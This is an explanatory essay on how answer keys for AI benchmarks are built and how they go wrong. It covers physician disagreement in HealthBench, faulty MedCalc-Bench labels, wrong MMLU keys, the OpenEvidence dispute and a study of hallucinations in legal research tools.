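Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement between physicians, while real medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. This may be because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled, and then agree on whether a reply conveys that. But if the conversation leaves out whether a woman is pregnant, one physician may assume that she isn't and another may want the reply to include that question. Across the whole dataset, disagreement was lowest on criteria about hedging (19.2%) and highest on those about asking for more context (30.0%).

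Better questions could prevent much of this disagreement. If evaluators supplied the missing details, and those 3,420 cases then had the same disagreement rate as the cases with no uncertainty, the rate across all three groups would fall from 19% to 13%. Borgohain and Mariathas are less hopeful, because the kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But that figure measures how well the kind of uncertainty predicts disagreement on individual cases, and a factor that predicts individual cases poorly can still add several points to an average. No physician marked the same case twice, so it is unclear how often the physicians would have disagreed with themselves.

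### How an expert scores against other experts

If experts disagree with each other, none of them can expect a perfect score against a key that the others wrote. Elangovan and colleagues model this as a series of coin tosses. Let *p* be the share of experts who choose the majority answer to a question. They assume that the key records the majority answer, that a further expert with similar training also chooses it with probability *p*, and that answers to different questions are independent. It follows that

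expected accuracy = p

If 60% of doctors back the majority answer to each of 100 questions, another doctor can expect to get about 60 right. The doctor's chance of getting 80 or more is about 1 in 60,000, but it rises to 99% if 90% of doctors back the majority answer. Luck matters far more in small tests. With ten questions and 60% agreement, the doctor has a 17% chance of scoring at least 80%.

When a condition is rare, a doctor can agree with the key on most patients even though most of the doctor's positive calls don't match it. Suppose the key marks 10 of 1,000 patients as ill and the rest as healthy, and another doctor agrees with it on 90% of the patients in each group. The doctor flags 9 of the 10 ill patients but also 99 of the other 990, so only 8% of the doctor's positive calls match the key.

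Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists set the answer key by majority vote for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and three others answered the same questions. The three had an average accuracy of about 0.95 where the five were unanimous and 0.63 where the five split three to two, close to the 0.60 that the model predicts. The same three radiologists thus had a measured error rate of about 5% or 37%, depending on how strongly the five agreed.

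The model also predicts scores on a mixture of easy and contested cases. For an enlarged heart, the five radiologists split three to two on 142 X-rays and four to one on 196, and were unanimous on 162. Averaging the agreement over all 500 gives an expected accuracy of about 80%, and the three radiologists scored 81%. (The mammography data offer no such test. Elangovan and colleagues had no independent doctor there, so they picked readings at random from the doctors who had set the key.)

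Differences between good and bad readers are also harder to see on contested cases. One of the nine findings was whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists were 98% accurate, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, two AI models from late 2025, were both 72% accurate. On the three-to-two cases, the radiologists fell to 67% and the models to 60% and 62%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to between 5 and 7. Across the nine findings, the older Gemini 2.5 even appeared better than Gemini 3 on the most contested cases, though it was worse on the unanimous ones.

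Some of these comparisons rest on very few X-rays. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists and Gemini 3 had almost the same overall F1 (0.68 and 0.66), a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. On the unanimous cases, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. But only about 6 of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart according to the key, so a handful of answers could have produced the difference.

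Elangovan and colleagues apply the same expected accuracy to machines, which goes too far because an AI system that has learned what most experts would say can give that answer every time, while a typical expert sometimes gives the minority answer. Suppose that 80% of all experts favour one answer on every question, and that five experts set the key by majority vote. The key will contain the favoured answer about 94% of the time. A sixth expert will match the key on about 77% of questions, while a system that always gives the favoured answer will match it on about 94%. The system seems to make a quarter as many mistakes as the expert, but its medical knowledge may be no better. Scoring higher than individual doctors against a consensus key shows that a system predicts the consensus better than they do.

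For yes-or-no questions, Elangovan and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the overall score alone when it is below 80%. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, with the number of experts per question and the number of questions in each group. This requires several opinions on each question, which are expensive to collect. A key with one opinion per question is no more certain, since experts still disagree but the evaluator can't see it.

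In a 2021 paper that extends the FDA's rule about the word "agreement" to AI, Chen, Mermel and Liu also show how widely agreement scores can vary. According to Borgohain and Mariathas's account of the paper, when experts reproduce only 70% of the key's answers, an AI system's agreement with the key could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. The formula for two-answer questions gives exactly this range if the system and the key are each wrong 30% of the time.

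### Keeping the disagreement in the key

An evaluator can also include experts' disagreement in the answer key. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) does this for photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses. At least three dermatologists looked at each case, and each listed one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood, with ties allowed.

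Earlier evaluations reduced these lists to one correct answer. A dermatologist's first choice earned 1 point, the second ½ and the third ⅓, with tied diagnoses sharing the points, and the diagnosis with the highest total became the key. In one case with six dermatologists, haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, gets 33% of the points, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, gets 27%. The key is therefore haemangioma alone, even though five of the dermatologists had listed melanoma and only four had listed haemangioma.

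Stutz and colleagues treat these percentages as estimates. They draw 1,000 plausible sets of percentages for each case, and melanoma has the highest percentage in some of them. The evaluator scores the system against the top diagnosis in each set and averages the scores. The sets vary less if the evaluator chooses to trust the dermatologists more, and with complete trust the system is again scored against a single answer.

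Two AI systems each named three possible diagnoses for this case. System A suggested haemangioma and two kinds of mole, and system B suggested haemangioma, one kind of mole and melanoma. Both are correct when graded against the single answer. B scores 99% or 100% against the draws, and A scores 52% or 70%, depending on the statistical model. A scores lower because it left out melanoma, which could kill the patient.

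In at least a quarter of all cases, the leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain. Scoring against a single answer usually overstated how often a system's three suggestions included the right one. How far accuracy drops under the new method depends on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists, so no single figure describes it. With a medium level of trust, one system's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, a range that a conventional score does not show.

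The systems did much worse when they had to name the same two or three leading diagnoses as the answer key. Their ranking also changed, which matters to a developer choosing among them.

Two dermatologists who reviewed especially uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and little of it to mistakes. This fits the HealthBench results. A biopsy might remove the doubt about a blurred photograph, while more opinions would only measure it more precisely. The distribution also contains only the diagnoses that dermatologists thought of, so if all of them overlook a melanoma, it will rank first in only a negligible share of the draws. Fewer dermatologists on average reviewed the high-risk cases, where a mistake would do the most harm, than the low-risk ones, even though they listed more different diagnoses for the high-risk cases.

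### Expert opinion and clinical guidelines

Physicians can also agree on a wrong answer. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion, which evidence-based medicine ranks below systematic reviews (studies that collect and assess all the research on a question). A rubric can therefore score a region's habits or one clinician's quirks as correct. They think the problem is worst in low- and middle-income countries, where local guidelines may differ from the rubric and HealthBench has little coverage of neglected tropical diseases.

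Each criterion would link to a specific version of a clinical guideline. Criteria backed by more certain evidence would count for more, with certainty rated using GRADE, a widely used system for assessing bodies of evidence. An evaluator could still override a guideline where the context called for it.

The complaint about regions has some support. *ClinConsensus* points out that HealthBench includes no guidelines specific to China. Recruiting physicians from 60 countries does not solve this problem if the rubric for a patient in Kenya reflects practice in Canada.

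But guidelines can't replace expert opinion entirely. The committees that write them often have to rely on judgment where trials are lacking. Guidelines also give little guidance on many things that a rubric covers, such as whether a reply should ask a question before giving advice. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench criteria, about 70% were classified as normative, meaning they call for a value judgment. This figure is rough because the models agreed only moderately. A guideline also wouldn't supply the missing patient details that seem to cause much of the disagreement among experts.

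Still, the disagreement data cannot resolve the objection, because physicians on a panel who all share an outdated habit will not disagree about it. Checking the rubric against a current guideline could expose an outdated drug dose or choice of treatment. A panel of physicians is probably a better judge of tone and of how much detail a worried parent needs.

### The dispute over OpenEvidence

In 2026 an argument over expert answer keys took on commercial importance. A study in *Nature Medicine* found that general-purpose models did better than two clinical AI tools, OpenEvidence and its rival UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions using the medical literature, and the company estimates that 40% of US physicians use it, according to Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR.

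The study began as a 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers. On MedQA, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.2% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. The gap was much wider on HealthBench, where GPT-5 scored 97.0% and OpenEvidence 74.3%.

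In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model was marking the answers, and another OpenAI model had come first. The reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and asked for physicians to judge the answers without knowing which system had written them. Another reviewer wondered whether the communication criteria were fair to tools that write for health professionals rather than patients.

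Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of three AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also added a new test based on 100 real questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its private version of GPT. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The ratings and the published HealthBench scores, which EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* lists, point the same way:

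| System | HealthBench, published version | Physicians' rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

OpenEvidence's HealthBench score was nearly 12 points lower than in the preprint. Its MedQA score was unchanged, which suggests that the researchers reused its old answers. If so, the drop came from a change in the marking or in the selection of questions rather than in the tool.

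Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes OpenEvidence's reply on LinkedIn. The company said that other models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. It also said that HealthBench rewards "arbitrary/subjective stylistic choices", such as when its tool lost 20% for not using a particular email header. It pointed out that the researchers had added the physicians' test only after the reviewers complained.

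The first two points weaken the benchmark results. MedQA and HealthBench are public, and the researchers concede that models may have trained on them. One email header doesn't show how often style determines a HealthBench score. But when the preprint compared the clinical tools as a group with the general models, it found significant differences in completeness, communication and awareness of context, and none in accuracy. However, a comparison of two tools with three models could easily miss a difference in accuracy.

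These objections are much weaker against the physicians' ratings. The questions were new, so no model could have memorised the answers, and all twelve physicians ranked the three general models above both clinical tools. The researchers added this test at a reviewer's request, which is how peer review should work. Kucharski also notes that OpenEvidence had advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam, and asks whether anyone would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly.

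The physicians' test has weaknesses of its own. Its questions came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT model, and may suit such models better than the questions clinicians take to a reference tool. The researchers describe agreement among the physicians as strong, with a Kendall's W of 0.651 on a scale from 0 to 1. That statistic measures how similarly the physicians ranked the systems, so they may still have disagreed a good deal about individual answers. OpenEvidence received only 2.84 for clarity, well below its overall rating, and no system produced significantly more harmful content or invented information than the others. Part of its deficit therefore came from how it presented its answers, which may matter to a busy doctor but is a different failing from giving wrong advice.

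The ratings, like the rubrics, record what physicians thought of an answer when they read it. Spichak notes a lack of independent evaluations and real-world data on whether either kind of tool improves patient outcomes.

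## Medical and examination keys built from records, formulas and textbooks

Some medical questions can be graded with less reliance on opinion than a rubric requires. Doctors use published formulas and points systems to calculate numbers such as a patient's risk of death or the dose of a drug. If the patient's record contains the facts needed for the calculation, an evaluator can work out the correct answer instead of asking a panel of physicians to agree on one.

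The LACE score, for example, predicts whether a patient will die or return to hospital soon after discharge. Suppose a man was admitted as an emergency (3 points), stayed four days (4 points), had other illnesses that score 2 on a standard index (2 points) and had visited the emergency department twice in the previous six months (2 points). His score is 11, and any doctor using the same chart and rule should get the same answer.

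MedCalc-Bench is a public benchmark of such calculations, released in 2024 by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and five medical schools. It covers 55 popular calculators. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's makers produced the key. They took patient notes from published case reports and used GPT-3.5 to match each note with a calculator. GPT-4, a stronger model, then extracted the values the calculator needed, and a script applied the formula. This gave 11,100 labels, of which 1,047 are for testing. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

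### Three faulty labels

GPT-4 misread a value in the case of a 58-year-old man with diabetes whose blood had become dangerously acidic. The question asked for his anion gap, a measure of unexplained acid in the blood, corrected for the blood protein albumin. The note doesn't give an albumin level. GPT-4 recorded it as 17.1 g/dL, which was the man's haemoglobin and is physiologically impossible for albumin. The script then calculated

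(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = 30 − 32.75 = −2.75

The uncorrected gap of 30 fits a severe build-up of acid, while the label of −2.75 suggests that he had none.

Some scripts were wrong too. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates a patient's consciousness by adding up scores for eye opening, speech and movement. MedCalc-Bench's script counted one value twice, so the label was too high, and GPT-4 may have read the note correctly.

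In other cases the question had no answer. One question asked for a woman's blood sodium, corrected for high blood sugar. High blood sugar draws water into the bloodstream and dilutes the sodium, and the correction allows for this. But the woman's blood sugar was dangerously low, so there was nothing to correct. The script applied the formula anyway and turned her measured sodium of 141 into 139.392. A system that declined to answer would be marked wrong, but copying out the 141 would count as correct because it is within 5% of the label.

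### Recomputing the labels

Ye and colleagues audited the test labels in three steps. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search, checked each label five times, along with the values and formula behind it. A label counted as a likely error if at least four of the five runs flagged it, and 279 of the 1,047 labels, or 26.6%, met this threshold. A physician picked seven of these to check and agreed with the model's assessment of all seven.

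The same model then recalculated the answers from only the note and the question, and could reply that the score was impossible to calculate. The five runs agreed closely enough to give a new label for 887 questions. The new label differed from the old one by more than 5% on 220 of them and was "unknown" on another 66. Those 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set. Ye and colleagues call this a minimum because it leaves out the 160 questions on which the runs did not agree.

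Finally, three physicians, all co-authors of the paper, worked out the answers to 50 questions chosen because the old and new labels differed greatly. The physicians saw neither label. Their answers matched the old label on 10 questions (20%) and the new label on 37 (74%).

Neither percentage describes the whole test set, because the sample was chosen to be contentious, but the sample suggests that 27.3% is not a true minimum. The physicians' answers matched the old label in a fifth of these disputed cases. If the same held for all 286, about 229 of the old labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. More old labels may be wrong among the 160 undecided questions, or where the old and new labels share a mistake. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that five runs of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way.

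Only one physician answered each question, so it is also unclear how often a second would have disagreed. Many of the notes describe weeks of treatment, and the questions rarely specify whether to score the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge, so a score calculated from a chart can depend on judgment.

The benchmark's makers had reviewed the test questions by hand before releasing them. Ye and colleagues also cite a later clinician review that recommended removing 10.3% of the questions but accepted the labels on the rest. Estimates of the answer key's error rate therefore depend heavily on how thoroughly reviewers check it.

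### The same answers against both keys

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues graded four leading AI models' answers to the 887 questions against both sets of labels. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones, which cut their measured error rates roughly in half.

A system that gave the new label every time would have scored only about 68% against the old key, so models had almost no room to improve their scores, and better models would have been hard to tell apart from the rest.

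The new scores may be too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the new key using web search and code, and the four models had the same kinds of tools, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Models also now get credit for abstaining on questions the new key marks as unanswerable. There were 66 of these before the physicians' corrections, so a model that abstained on all of them would have gained about 7 points from that change alone.

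The choice of labels also affected a product announcement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quoted MedCalc-Bench scores when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, but did not specify which version of the benchmark it had used. Ye and colleagues tested two of the models on the original version and on version 1.2, a later revision by one of the benchmark's makers:

| Model | Anthropic's figure | Original version | Version 1.2 |
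|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.4% | 62.6% | 80.5% |

Anthropic's figures are much closer to the results on the original version, so the company probably used the old labels and understated its own models' accuracy. An 8-point gap remains for Sonnet, which might come from differences in the prompt or in how the evaluators extracted the answers. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the answer key, because the revision replaced about 70% of the test questions and labels, and some of the new questions may be easier.

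### Training on faulty labels

Developers also use benchmark labels to train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its answer matches the label, so if the label is wrong, it rewards a wrong answer. To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues used this method to train two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 questions, one with the old labels and the other with the new ones.

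Both copies started at 28% accuracy on the 50 questions that the physicians had answered. After training, the copy given the old labels reached 38.4% and the copy given the new labels reached 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points. The reported confidence interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty of testing on only 50 questions. These were also the kind of questions on which the choice of labels matters most. On all 887 questions the difference was 8.7 points, but that answer key came from the same source as the new training labels. On MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench the difference was about 1 point. Errors in the old labels seem to have reduced the gains from training mainly on the task the labels came from. Accuracy on that task still improved, presumably because most of the old labels were right.

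### Supplying the formula

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) checked all 55 of the benchmark's scripts against published sources, with help from AI models, and fixed more than 20 mistakes. The script for an index of chronic illness misspelled "liver disease", so patients with the condition never received points for it. Another script converted fentanyl patch doses to morphine equivalents using a factor of 0.13, but US guidance from 2022 gives 2.4.

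Krohn-Grimberghe then ran an "open-book" test on a revised version of the benchmark, MedCalc-Bench Verified, in which the prompt included the calculator's formula and scoring rules. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, improved from 51.9% to 81.5% accuracy on 1,100 questions. A related model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. Adding instructions to work step by step made little difference.

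With those instructions, GLM-4.6V still got 198 questions wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, answered 140 of them correctly. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of the other 58 to faults in the key or the grading and considers 10 too ambiguous to judge. That leaves 29 likely mistakes by GPT-5.2. This is under 3% of the test, assuming that GPT-5.2 would also have correctly answered every question that GLM-4.6V got right.

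Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark mostly tests memory for formulas and precise arithmetic. Doctors look formulas up, and a hospital could give its AI tool a calculator, so the closed-book error rate is a poor guide to how often such a tool would be wrong. Finding the right values in the chart matters more, and Krohn-Grimberghe recommends scoring that skill separately from the final answer.

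But the formulas came from the benchmark's own code and so also showed the models which version to use, which means the improvement was not purely a matter of memory. A model that had applied a different, equally valid version would now match the key without getting any better at medicine. Krohn-Grimberghe also scored answers against corrected formulas where these applied, so the 81.5% isn't directly comparable with the best earlier published score of 74%.

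### Wrong keys in examination questions

The person who writes a multiple-choice exam question usually supplies the key, drawing on textbooks and course material. MMLU, one of the best-known AI benchmarks, has about 14,000 such questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked a sample by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain errors. Virology and professional law were among the subjects with the most errors. Models sometimes gave the answer in the original key even when it was wrong, which may mean they had memorised the test.

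In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used AI models to find wrong answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance settled 63 of these cases, partly by using the earlier hand review. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

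One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only what a country produces itself.

This method misses many wrong keys. The hand review had already corrected the keys to 85 of the questions, and all twelve models' answers differed from the old key on only 34 (40%) of these. If the method finds the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed cases imply about 158 in total, or 3% of the questions. The best models now make so few mistakes on tests like this that wrong keys on 3% of questions could account for a large part of their measured error rate.

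Similarly, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* found seven questions in a harder version of MMLU on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But agreement is weaker evidence of a faulty key when the models are less capable or the questions are harder. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 59% of MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On MedXpertQA, which is much harder, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong according to the key, and it is unlikely that most of those keys are wrong.

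### Medical examinations

MedQA, the test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, seems to have few questions that defeat every model. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave it to twelve models along with three other medical question sets:

| Question set | Questions | Missed by all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 12 (0.9%) |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) |
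| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |
| MedBullets (exam preparation) | 303 | 5 (1.7%) |

On 94 of these 107 questions, at least eight models chose the same answer. Some of the MedMCQA questions had garbled options. In PubMedQA, models use a study's abstract to answer its research question with "yes", "no" or "maybe", and several disputes were about whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". The best PubMedQA score has risen only from 81.2% in 2023 to 81.6%, and disputable keys may be part of the reason.

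A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions. It made the same judgment about 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 left the ranking of the twelve models unchanged. But the top four were within 0.7 points of each other on MedQA, or about nine questions, so a few wrong keys could change which ranks first.

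No clinician confirmed these judgments, and an AI auditor may share the other models' mistakes. The closest thing to an independent check was a veterinarian's review of 50 graded answers, which flagged two of the keys. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* is more cautious. It uses data on which models answered each question correctly to flag suspect questions in MedQA, parts of MMLU and the legal benchmark LegalBench, then leaves experts to decide whether they are faulty. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* sorts the faults into ambiguous questions, wrong keys and bad grading, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" when the answer is "4".

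In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which uses Taiwanese examination questions, the keys for repeated questions agreed across years 99.91% of the time. This consistency alone does not prove that the keys are right, because an error that examiners copied from one year to the next would also count as agreement.

An examination key also depends on the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from three of the question sets and had an AI judge compare the written answers with the key, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Without the options, the models lost a useful hint, but the key could also leave out reasonable answers. If a question asks for the best next test and the key is "ultrasound", a CT scan may be a reasonable answer that was not among the original four options.

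### Keys that language models write or check

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would avoid many of its misreadings in MedCalc-Bench. The remaining errors may be harder to notice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an AI checker had accepted as faithful to European heart guidelines. Five were wrong, though none was an outright invention. Two answers, for instance, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Under MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance, 175 would have counted as correct.

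A second AI judge helped locate the errors. The experts found mistakes in 27.3% of the accepted claims that it disputed, compared with 2.2% of claims picked at random. Disputed entries are therefore a good place for experts to start, but checking only those would miss mistakes that the models share. In an example from *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems searched company filings for financial limits set by lenders. Two AI readers then read samples of the filings in full. They confirmed that there was a limit in all 40 sampled filings where the four systems had agreed there was one, but they also found a limit in 11 filings where all four had agreed there was none.

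### When the rule changes

A key that was correct when written can also become wrong later. Doctors convert opioid doses into an equivalent dose of morphine to judge how dangerous they are. For methadone doses above 60 mg a day, older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a conversion factor of 12. The current guideline uses 4.7 and warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at higher doses. A methadone dose of 70 mg a day would convert to 840 mg of morphine under the old rule and 329 mg under the new one. Ye and colleagues note that guidance in some states, including Maryland and Utah, still reflects the old rule, so the right answer may depend on where the patient lives as well as on the date.

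An outdated key penalises systems that have learned the current rule and rewards those that haven't, so it can reverse a ranking. An audit that judges old labels by current rules has the opposite problem. Ye and colleagues told their model to follow up-to-date guidelines, so it may have rejected some labels that were correct under an earlier version. Krohn-Grimberghe's list of mistakes likewise includes a script for MELD-Na, a liver disease score, which the audit updated to the newer MELD 3.0.

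Naming the rule in the question would avoid much of this. A question that specifies the CDC's 2022 conversion factors has one answer in every state, and that answer won't change when the next guideline appears. Testing whether a system knows which rule is current requires a separate question that includes a date.

Answer keys calculated by a script are fairly easy to update, since changing one factor corrects every label that depends on it, but someone has to reread examination questions one at a time. Either way, each update makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. MedCalc-Bench released two revisions in November 2025 and another in December, with only brief notes on the changes, while outside researchers and companies kept using the original.

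## Legal answers checked against cases and statutes

Lawyers back up statements about the law by citing statutes and earlier judgments, so an evaluator can look up the authorities in an AI system's answer. The check can have up to four steps:

1. Does the cited authority exist?
2. Does it support what the answer claims?
3. Is it still good law, or has a later court or legislature overturned it?
4. Does it apply to this question, in this jurisdiction?

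An answer must pass every step the evaluator includes, so adding a step can raise the measured error rate but never lower it.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 case from a federal court in Virginia. The answer passes the first step because the case exists, but it fails the second because Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion.

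Some errors appear only at the third step. According to another Lexis+ AI answer, courts still judge abortion restrictions by whether they impose an "undue burden". The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes this standard and that no court has overturned. But the standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. To catch the mistake, an evaluator has to check the law behind the cited case as well as the case itself.

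The fourth step identifies irrelevant authorities, which can be real, accurately described and still good law. For example, when a question concerned deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court.

An evaluator who checks only citations will also miss false claims that have none. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a competing tool from Thomson Reuters, sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the answer still states the overruled rule but lacks the citation that could have alerted a reader to the error.

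### Testing legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research tools. They publicly registered the questions beforehand so they could not select them based on the tools' performance. Eighty were general questions, such as "What are the four fair use factors?" Seventy had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the year of a decision.

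The tools were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and a second Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. All three use *retrieval-augmented generation*: they search a database for relevant documents, then pass these to a language model to write the answer. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without a database. They tested Westlaw in late May 2024 and the others between 22 March and 22 April.

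The researchers marked every answer by hand. Any false statement, even one irrelevant to the question, made an answer incorrect. They then judged whether each correct answer was *grounded*, meaning that suitable legal sources supported its main claims. An answer was "hallucinated" if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support the claim. It was "incomplete" if the tool refused to answer, gave irrelevant information or cited nothing for a main claim. Only answers that were both correct and grounded were "accurate".

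| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) |

A fourth coder who had seen only the written instructions re-marked 48 of the answers to test the marking, and gave the same verdict on 41 of them (85.4%), for a kappa of 0.77. The HealthBench physicians' kappa was much lower, at just under 0.4, perhaps because the legal coders could look up the answer, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The legal coders still disagreed on almost 15% of the sample, which is close to the hallucination rate of the two best tools. These disagreements partly cancel out, and they are unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 33%.

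The answer key was meant to reflect the law itself, but a good part of it came from expert opinion instead of cases and statutes. The researchers took the answers to 20 questions from BARBRI, a company that prepares students for the bar exam, and the answers to another 50 from the benchmark LegalBench. For 20 questions about legal doctrines, they relied on their own knowledge. Where federal appeals courts disagreed, the researchers took each court's position from Bloomberg Law articles and checked whether later cases had overruled it.

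The questions were also deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues tested whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as some vendors claimed. They do not present 17% or 33% as the error rate a lawyer would see in everyday use.

### The same hallucination rate with far fewer accurate answers

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 questions, but Lexis+ AI gave 131 accurate answers and Ask Practical Law AI gave 40. The accurate counts differ because more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete. If incomplete answers were excluded for both tools, the hallucination rate would be 46% for Ask Practical Law AI (34 of 74) and 21% for Lexis+ AI (34 of 165).

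Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles about legal practice by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases or statutes. It accurately answered 17 of 20 LegalBench questions that ask for well-established rules, but only 23 of the other 182 questions. Its answers to all 20 questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another were incomplete. A lawyer who needs an outline of a well-established rule might find the tool more useful than its overall accuracy suggests.

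GPT-4 has the highest hallucination rate of the four but answers accurately more often than either Thomson Reuters tool. The researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to answer questions that the legal tools declined. On these figures, a lawyer who checks every source might prefer it to Westlaw, but neither is reliable enough to use without checking.

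The rule that any false statement makes an answer wrong also penalises long answers. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If hallucinations were spread evenly through the text and Lexis+ AI's answers were as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate, excluding incomplete answers, would rise from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length can explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

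### What vendors meant by "hallucination"

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, whatever the question, would be hallucination-free. Lexis+ AI may not always have met even this standard, since Paul McGreel reported in 2024 that it had cited cases dated 2025.

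Thomson Reuters was less consistent in how it defined hallucination. One executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, and treated other mistakes as a separate matter of accuracy. Another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false", which would cover a wrong account of a real case but perhaps not an answer that is mostly right. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts".

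The vendors' definitions would give much lower error rates than the study's definition, but the published results are not detailed enough to calculate all of those rates. Magesh and colleagues combine false answers and correct answers with unsuitable citations into one total. They also judged groundedness only for correct answers, so an answer with both a false statement and a bad citation counts only as incorrect.

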